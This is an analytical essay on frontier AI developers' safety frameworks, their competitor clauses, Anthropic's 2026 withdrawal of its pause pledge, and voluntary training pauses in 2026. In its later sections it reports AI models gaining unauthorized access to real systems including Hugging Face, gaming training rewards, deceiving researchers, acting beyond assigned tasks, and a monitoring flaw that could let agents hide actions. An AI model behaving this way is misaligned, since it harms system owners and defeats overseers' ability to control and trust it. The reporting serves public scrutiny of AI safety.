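Google DeepMind added a provision about rivals to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, it lets the company use "marginal risk increases relative to competitors to justify deployment decisions". Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other models. If a rival's public model already gives attackers most of the help that Google DeepMind's new model would give, the company can count the small added risk in favour of releasing its model, even if the total danger is high.

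Stelling and colleagues mention no conditions like OpenAI's. They note that Google DeepMind aims to inform governments when a model reaches one of its thresholds and poses a material risk to public safety, but has not committed to publishing its test results. The company could rely on the provision without outsiders learning of it.

Meta's framework includes a comparison with existing models in its threshold. It divides catastrophic outcomes into threat scenarios, such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network. A model crosses the threshold only if it "would uniquely enable" a scenario. If an attacker could do the same with an existing model, the duty to stop development does not apply. Meta does not have to decide to relax its safeguards in that case, because the framework never required them.

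The word "uniquely" also leaves open whether Meta compares what models are capable of or what attackers can actually do with them. A rival's model might be capable of running the attack but have safeguards that prevent nearly everyone from using it that way. Meta's model would still count as unique if Meta compares what attackers can actually do, but if it compares only capabilities, Meta would not have to safeguard its own model.

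| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | The model adds little risk beyond competitors' models | Attackers could already carry out the scenario by other means |
| Effect | Weaker safeguards in that area | A stronger case for release | The model stays below the threshold |
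| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate; a board committee can reverse | An "appropriate governance function" | A leadership team |
| Disclosure | Public acknowledgement and supporting information | None specific to the provision | None specific to the test |
| Known use | None | None | None |

Google DeepMind and Meta don't have to announce when they use their competitor clauses, so the absence of a known use is little evidence that they haven't used them. The wording of these clauses dates from 2025. Both companies have since updated their frameworks, and a later version may treat rivals differently. Anthropic's policy also had a competitor clause at the time of the SaferAI study.

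### How one company's clause can set off another's

Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline others measure themselves against falls too. In an invented example, companies A and B each let through 10 of every 1,000 dangerous requests. Each allows itself to let through up to 20% more than the other, on the ground that the added risk is small. A moves to 12, B then moves to 14.4, and A can then move to 17.3. After five moves each, A lets through 52 requests and B lets through 62. Neither has broken its own rules, because each move stayed within 20% of the other company's rate at the time.

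Under Meta's test, safeguards can be dropped in a single step. If company A releases a model that makes an attack possible, company B's model no longer makes that attack uniquely possible, so B can release it without the safeguards that the threshold would have required. If A uses the same test, it can then point to B's model and drop its own safeguards.

OpenAI's duty to stay more protective than the rival prevents the slow decline if both companies adopt it. With A and B both at 10, neither can cite the other as a reason to loosen its safeguards, because it would end up less protective. But if a careless third company lets through 100, this condition would allow A and B to slip almost to 100 as well, so the most careless developer would set the limit for everyone.

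If only B accepts the condition, A can still make its safeguards 20% weaker than B's, and B can then weaken its own until they are only slightly stronger than A's. The decline continues, but more slowly. B could end it sooner by treating A's slightly weaker safeguards as comparable to its own, because B's clause would then not apply.

The condition about overall risk could stop the decline in all of these cases, depending on the baseline a company uses. A series of small changes could pass if OpenAI compared each one with the risk just before it, but would eventually fail if OpenAI compared their combined effect with the risk before anyone had lowered a safeguard. OpenAI's framework does not specify a baseline, though it could, as it did for biology by using the tools available in 2021.

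Publicly acknowledging a loosened commitment lets customers, employees and legislators object before the change spreads, but it also gives rivals the confirmation they need to invoke their own clauses.

A competitor clause could also work as a deterrent, like the threat of retaliation in the repeated two-company game. Publishing the clause makes the threat more credible, so it might persuade a rival to stay careful. This would only work if the retaliation would hurt the rival. A developer that has never promised anything may not mind if OpenAI becomes less careful. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. The downward spiral is also hypothetical, since Stelling and colleagues infer it from the wording and do not report a case.

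### Weaker wording without an explanation

Companies can also loosen a framework by rewriting it. xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions while Stelling and colleagues were scoring the frameworks, so the researchers could compare the old and new wording.

xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to outside red-team tests of its safeguards. In the finished version of August, which came out months after xAI's own deadline, xAI wrote only that it "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify". xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Between the two versions it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests, according to an AI Lab Watch assessment that Stelling and colleagues cite.

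Given the order of events, xAI may have deleted a limit because its model had crossed it, though the February text was a draft and xAI may never have considered its limits binding. Even if that is why xAI deleted the limit, a company that wants to sell a model has a reason to delete an inconvenient limit whether or not it has rivals.

Google DeepMind's changes are harder to excuse in this way, because version 2.0 was a finished framework. Stelling and colleagues found these differences, among others:

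| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a safety case, the evidence that a model's risk is acceptable | The company "will" update it | The company "may" update it if monitoring after release shows a need |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, such as double the rate of 2020–2024 | Substantial acceleration over "historical rates" |
| Cyberattack thresholds | Two, with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
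| Oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision | Marginal risk can justify release |

Some of these changes could be improvements. A doubling of research speed may have proved impossible to measure, and a company may strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying its public description of them. Version 3.0 was also the only one of the 12 frameworks to cover all four kinds of risk that Stelling and colleagues looked for. They object that neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly justified its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies were correcting their commitments or retreating from them. The motive for the provision on competitors is clearer, because Google DeepMind mentions rivals in it. The provision shows that competition influenced the drafting, but not that competition has yet led to the release of a dangerous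 model.

Companies can easily explain changes to their safety frameworks. Anthropic published long reasons when it removed its pause pledge in 2026. In the change log for its 2025 framework, OpenAI admitted, for example, that it was giving lower priority to safety drills because it preferred continuous testing. But in the same log, OpenAI introduced the competitor clause with the words "clarify our focus on marginal risk". Those words alone would not tell a reader that OpenAI had given itself permission to lower safeguards.

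### OpenAI's rewrite after the summer of 2026

OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it expected to update the text again before any of its models reached a Critical level. By 7 August 2026, weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it had evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 18 August it announced that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, and that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite had already begun.

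Astra reached the Critical level before the new text appeared. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model as Critical on 1 September and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases during training and wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify them. On 5 November it rated another model Critical under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the April 2025 version by the start of December.

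OpenAI had said only that it "expected" to update the framework first, so it is hard to call the delay a broken commitment. The rule about halting development is firmer, but it depends on a standard that OpenAI had not defined. In August, when OpenAI still thought only that Astra might be Critical, it continued some of the model's training under new security requirements and kept many other tasks paused. It was up to OpenAI to decide whether those requirements met a Critical standard.

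The new practices are stricter than the old ones in several ways. OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release to customers. It also says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, whereas the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for reviewing every covered release. The difference may be just loose wording. But OpenAI can change a practice that exists only in a blog post without the review that the framework requires for amendments. The framework's competitor clause also remains in force as long as the 2025 text does.

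### The case for leaving a way out

Defenders of competitor clauses argue that a fixed threshold can leave the careful company worse off. Stelling and colleagues attribute this view to the Frontier Model Forum, which wrote in 2025 that static thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards, as happens in the two-company game. The public may not gain either, if customers move to the less careful company's model.

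The reasoning about marginal risk is also sound in some cases. If anyone can download a rival's unguarded model and keep it permanently, strict safeguards on a second model of equal ability may prevent little harm. The reasoning is weaker when the rival runs the model on its own servers and could later fix or withdraw it. A second company that had loosened its safeguards in response would then have created a danger that might outlast the first. OpenAI's clause partly allows for this, because it requires the company to stay more protective than the rival, so OpenAI would have to tighten its safeguards again if the rival improved its own.

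Another argument for these clauses is that they are more honest. A company that expects to give way under pressure misleads the public if it promises never to do so. Publishing an exception lets legislators see in advance when the company may depart from its promise, and gives the company a rule to follow under pressure. This defence is weaker if the company can apply the exception in private, because the public then gets little more warning than it would from a promise the company intended to break. The defence therefore fits OpenAI's clause better than Google DeepMind's or Meta's, since OpenAI has said what would trigger an exception and has promised to announce it.

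OpenAI has since called for common safety standards. In a post that the Greek outlet InfoCom covered on 1 December, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability limits. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, such standards would keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. Altman and Brockman cited OpenAI's decision to pause training in September, which they said hurt it competitively. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

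The proposal does not yet remove that uncertainty, which would make a competitor clause hard to apply. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's summary of TechCrunch reporting, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

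A law would not automatically close the exceptions. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that uses its competitor clause has still followed its framework. Companies may also set out their legal duties in a separate document. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of its wider approach to specific regulatory obligations, so a regulator may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. To remove the competitive pressure behind the clauses, legislators would have to set minimum safeguards themselves or forbid companies from lowering theirs because a rival has.

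## Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in 2026

Most evidence that competition weakens safety promises is indirect. But on 24 February 2026, Anthropic publicly cited other developers' conduct as a reason for withdrawing its pledge to stop training and releasing models when its safeguards fell short. It also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals.

### The pledge of 2023 and the exception for rivals

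Anthropic (2023) launched its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the day and ASL-3 for the next level of risk. It committed Anthropic to pause scaling, delay release, or both if the company became able to build stronger models faster than it could meet the safety procedures for their level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part.

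The exception for rivals was narrow at first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, notes that in 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic gave the example of a global catastrophe that was imminent because a bad actor was scaling recklessly, and that AI would help to stop.

The second version, from October 2024, had a much wider competitor clause. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own. OpenAI's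 later clause also requires a public acknowledgement, but no lobbying. Anthropic does not appear to have used its clause.

Anthropic had already loosened other parts of the policy. In the first version, it committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On 31 March 2025 it dropped the commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, because dangerous capabilities do not appear in neat groups. In May it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 without having specified the ASL-4 safeguards. Eight days before that model's release, it also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so a few employees capable of theft made little difference. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*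 appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum that month.

Both changes came with published reasons, and both came shortly before Anthropic would have had to meet the stricter wording.

The pledge survived these revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the May 2025 version, still describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had not yet reached two thresholds. The first was a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards. The second was a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development, which would require, at a minimum, security able to protect the model's weights from theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic wrote that the policy's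 safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a complete rewrite that separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by state-level attackers is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also no longer promises to make a written case that it has contained the risks of a model that can do the work of an entry-level researcher.

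The company kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also kept the officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its procedures.

The main additions are Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. An outside reviewer must examine the report only if it covers a model powerful enough to transform research and Anthropic has heavily redacted the public version. Anthropic must also maintain the Roadmap, a public list of goals that it will grade itself against but that are "not hard commitments".

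An appendix sets out when rivals' conduct would still oblige Anthropic to hold back. The table compares what the appendix and the earlier policy, as written, would each require for a model with inadequate safeguards that could dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Situation | October 2024 to February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Pause | Delay until the safeguards are adequate or the lead is gone |
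| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Pause | Delay until Anthropic does at least as well |
| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | May lower safeguards, with the duties to acknowledge the risk and lobby | May go ahead and must explain why in a Risk Report |
| Anthropic cannot tell how far rivals have got or how careful they are | Pause | May go ahead and must explain why in a Risk Report |

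The last row matters most, because Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know which situation it is in. Uncertainty about rivals left the pledge in force under the old policy, but leaves Anthropic free to proceed under the new one. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal. They say the company used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if others were careless, and now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others are careful or far behind.

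The two promises to delay also apply only to models that could transform research. Neither would apply to a model that could help experts design a new biological weapon but could not transform research, even if Anthropic had no close competitor. For such a model, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers.

Third, if Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival has adopted a significantly better safeguard, and could do the same at comparable or lower cost, it promises to make "a significant effort" to match that safeguard. It does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

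Anthropic may also use an argument from marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must then describe how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. This procedure is stricter than Google DeepMind's or Meta's for similar reasoning, though every approval still comes from within Anthropic's governance.

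### The revisions after February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, records them.

- **Version 3.1 (2 April):** Anthropic added that it might pause in situations the appendix does not cover. The current wording is that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.
- **Version 3.2 (29 April):** The Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.
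- **Version 3.3 (26 May):** Anthropic revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.
- **Version 3.4 (8 July):** Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, but it now has to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

The changes to oversight mostly tighten the policy, but the changes to the threshold for automated research are harder to judge. Under the February version, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic adjusted the definition in April and July. It now says the threshold would not be crossed even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, as long as other obstacles kept the overall pace steady.

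Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". That may be true, and a steady pace is less alarming than a sudden jump. But both promises to delay depend on this threshold, so whenever Anthropic redefines it, Anthropic also changes when it has to stop.

### Reasons with and without rivals

In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would determine the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point to TIME, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead"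 (quoted in Mowshowitz).

Anthropic (2026) gave different reasons in its announcement the same day. It blamed the combination of ambiguous thresholds, an "anti-regulatory political climate", and higher-level safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone. Competition from rivals is part of the background to this explanation, but it is not one of the three reasons.

The evidence was most ambiguous in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A laboratory trial with human participants also gave ambiguous results, and it took so long that stronger models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it could not make a convincing case with this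 evidence.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said it was mainly about correcting design flaws in the old policy, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. One flaw was that the pledge gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its models. As Williams and Freund explain, admitting that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky said he felt that pressure, but he did not think it had led the company to make any unreasonable judgements.

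Imagining Anthropic without any rivals helps to separate these reasons.

| Reason | Would it remain without rivals? |
|---|---|
| Less careful developers would set the pace during a pause | No |
| Governments have not imposed common rules | Mostly not, since a lone developer could pause without them |
| Nobody can tell clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold | Yes |
| The higher safeguards are too hard for one company | Partly, since a lone developer could wait for them but might still need government help |
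| The pledge rewards low estimates of danger | Partly, since a pause would still cost money but would not hand customers to a rival |

Competition therefore explains more of the decision than the announcement's list suggests, because it makes several of the other problems worse. But it does not explain all of it, since a company with no competitors would also have struggled to run a policy built on thresholds it could not measure.

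Anthropic's evidence that the higher safeguards were out of reach is weaker than it looks. In its announcement, Anthropic quotes a report by RAND, a research organization, that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible". But the minimum that Anthropic dropped was protection against state-level thieves, which Williams and Freund equate with SL4, the level below. Anthropic did acknowledge in the old policy that more might be needed. In version 3.0, it also recommends roughly SL4 to the whole industry for models that can automate AI research. Karnofsky's argument is better because it concerns time. He saw no plausible way to withstand state-backed attackers by the time the models arrived, other than pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting use almost as severely.

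### How far to trust the company's explanation

A company that wants to excuse itself has good reason to blame its rivals, since "the others would not stop" sounds better than "stopping would have cost us too much". Anthropic may also want to promote regulation. In version 3.0 it writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, possibly under national law. That conclusion is much easier to defend if a careful company cannot remain careful on its own.

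The explanation is more credible because Anthropic could have avoided the embarrassment by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it could easily comply. Anthropic considered this in its announcement and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it accepted headlines such as the Wall Street Journal's "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". A company rarely volunteers that it would not keep its best-known promise, so the admission is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders were unwilling to pause alone, but weaker evidence of their reasons.

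Anthropic's competitor clause of 2024 shows that it was worried about rivals long before 2026, so it did not invent this reason to justify the change. But a long-standing worry cannot by itself explain why the company changed the policy when it did. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalled staff discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Anthropic then published two more versions that kept the pledge, including the one that called the safeguards achievable. So the decision does not look like a quick reaction to a particular rival's release.

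The old competitor clause already let Anthropic go ahead if a careless rival did, and the company now gives that situation as its reason for dropping the pledge. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used the exception when it had to. But the clause did not let Anthropic cross a threshold first, when no rival had crossed it or was about to. Mowshowitz regards the freedom to go first as the real change, and thinks Anthropic was by then arguably in the lead. Appendix A limits this freedom only if the lead is large and clear.

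Karnofsky doubted that using the exception would alarm anyone, because Anthropic would be unable to prove that the danger was high. He thought other companies would learn only that such policies could be scrapped when they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund add that the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. These objections are reasonable, and because they concern the exception's design, they support Karnofsky's emphasis on a faulty policy more than the introduction's emphasis on competition.

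Version 3.0 of the policy describes the race as a collective action problem, but Karnofsky rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He believed that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. In the two-company game described earlier, both companies prefer mutual restraint to a race. If Karnofsky is right, some of Anthropic's rivals do not share that preference, and no voluntary agreement would hold them. That would strengthen the case for a law, provided that it reached those rivals.

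Anthropic's conduct on regulation is one test of its sincerity. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but argue that a company that believes this should push harder for strong rules than Anthropic had, though they acknowledge that the political climate made this difficult. Outsiders could better test Anthropic's explanation with its board papers, or with an internal estimate of what a pause would cost if competitors paused too and if they did not, but Anthropic has published neither.

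### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Mowshowitz argues that because people relied on the pledge and Anthropic benefited from their reliance, it must accept the loss of trust even if dropping the pledge was the right decision. He also credits Anthropic for admitting the change early instead of waiting until a release forced it to.

The strongest evidence for his view is what Anthropic's staff told others. When a critic complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the pledge. Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum popular with AI safety researchers, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, said the company and its staff had used the pledge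 to dismiss critics and recruit people worried about safety. He said they had also used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider stricter rules. If he is right about the last point, the pledge may have delayed laws that could have replaced it, though he names no particular bill.

Defenders reply that the policy always allowed revision and had contained an exception for rivals since 2023. Hubinger says he had claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Thomas agrees that this quotation is a poor example of the problem, but he concedes that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this "pretty poor judgement", including his own. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic was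 responsible for the impression.

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and say the rewrite only weakens its commitment to stronger ones in future. This significantly limits the harm so far, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, because the pledge was always about future models.

None of these critics identifies a model that Anthropic trained or released without the safeguards its policy required at the time, so the evidence suggests that Anthropic loosened its commitment rather than broke it. People can still reasonably feel deceived by a change that the policy's text allowed. A reader who took "unilaterally adopting" literally would not have guessed that a footnote made the whole pledge conditional. Someone who chose an employer because of the pledge lost something regardless of the footnote.

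In 2025 Anthropic listed its separate Seoul commitments among those its policy helped to satisfy. If the Seoul text lets signatories revise only their methods, Anthropic would still break its commitment by releasing a model whose severe risks it could not keep below its thresholds. If the text also lets them revise the commitments themselves, Anthropic was free to drop that promise once it had told the public and given its reasons, as it did in February.

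Supporters of the change disagree about its effects. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives, because they think a company that won't keep a promise should say so. They expect the Risk Reports to make Anthropic's decisions easier to examine. But they also think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because disclosing a danger in a report will cause less outcry than breaking a famous promise. They worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing similar reports.

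### Whether the old pledge would have forced a pause

According to Anthropic, the pledge had not yet required a pause. The company wrote that it was changing the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and that the situation in which a careful developer pauses while others rush ahead "has not yet arisen". The highest level it had activated was ASL-3, whose safeguards it introduced in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. There is no record of a pause under the policy between September 2023 and February 2026.

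Outsiders cannot fully check this. The 2025 version required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. But Anthropic made these judgements itself, under the pressure that Karnofsky described, and it admitted in the announcement that some models had "clearly approached" thresholds without saying which models. ASL-4 also remained undefined. If a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, Anthropic would first have had to specify the missing safeguards, and how long it had to wait would have depended on how hard they were to meet.

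Karnofsky said Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. That made triggering the pledge likely enough to plan for, and the company decided in advance that it would not pause alone.

The case gives the third premise its clearest support so far, since a company that had made safety part of its public identity found a unilateral pledge too burdensome to keep and cited its rivals as one reason. But Anthropic was predicting the effects of competition before any recorded pause had tested the pledge, and the person who led the rewrite thought the policy's own faults mattered more. Anthropic also still paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, when it had no pledge to do so.

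## Cases in 2026 where companies held back without a legal duty

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both gave up time or sales in a close race without a law forcing them to. They paused training, limited what customers could do with a new model, and cancelled a planned release. One genuine case of voluntary restraint is enough to disprove the claim that competition always defeats it. Advocates of binding law can still make the weaker claim that companies hold back too briefly, too late or too selectively for the public to rely on it.

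The table lists the main cases roughly in the order they began.

| What the company did | What prompted it | How long it lasted | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | Faults its own staff had found | About a month from April | Over |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | July incident | Two weeks | Over |
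| OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | July incident and early evidence about Astra | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | Its own incidents, disclosed in July | Several weeks | Mostly over by 31 August |
| OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra and limited its cyber features | A rule in its safety framework | 25 days until OpenAI judged it safe to release; limits from launch | Released in September |
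| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | September incident | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Permanent | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic delayed its next large training run | No incident, by its own account | At least six weeks from November | Planned for January 2027 |

### The pauses of summer 2026

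Several of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Companies run this training in "environments", which are scored practice tasks. A model can learn to get the reward by cheating. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had identified their environments as one source of the summer's problems.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they also got into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while smaller training runs and tests continued. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August, but has not said when that hold began.

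OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure. It estimated that its monitoring for dangerous behaviour now uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. A month later, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had since paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models. By then it had resumed most of the training, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

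Outsiders learned of this pause only when Anthropic chose to announce it. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause, which was not identical to OpenAI's and covered only some environments. The sequence shows how little rivals and the public may know about which companies are holding back.

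Anthropic had also acted before the July incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. By spring the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

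That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. These decisions are some of the best evidence for voluntary restraint, because the company gave up product work before the publicized incidents. But they are self-reported, and Anthropic described them only after the incidents had given it a reason to show that it had been careful. The company also had a self-interested reason to improve security, which protects its own property.

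### Astra and the rule written in advance

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned on 7 August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, then slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. This is the only case in the table in which a company held back because of a commitment it had already published.

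When OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. It warned other customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These limits and interruptions had a commercial cost, but OpenAI restricted access to the features rather than abandoning them.

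OpenAI may have faced some legal pressure in the Astra case, since California's law might cover this promise. OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient. The case is therefore good evidence that a written commitment can slow a company down, but weaker evidence that it would do so if the company's leaders wanted to go ahead.

### A second pause and a cancelled release

OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models on about 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after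 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed together.

This pause went further than OpenAI's published rules required. Under the monitoring system it announced in August, staff had to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert about it within 30 minutes. The system did not require OpenAI to stop training all of its most capable models.

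Outside reviewers partly checked OpenAI's safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

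OpenAI made a different kind of sacrifice when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to sell within weeks. The model was due in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks.

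OpenAI's own explanation was milder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model was not as good as it wanted at staying within its authorization and at telling users what it had done. Those are safety problems, but also defects in a product meant to work unsupervised, so even a company with no concern for the public might have cancelled the model to protect its reputation with customers.

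OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The older model had been due in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade. Bloomberg reported OpenAI's claim that the new version beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Anthropic wanted stronger protection for the model's weights and better alignment, which means that the model behaves as its developers intend. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Amodei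 as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay.

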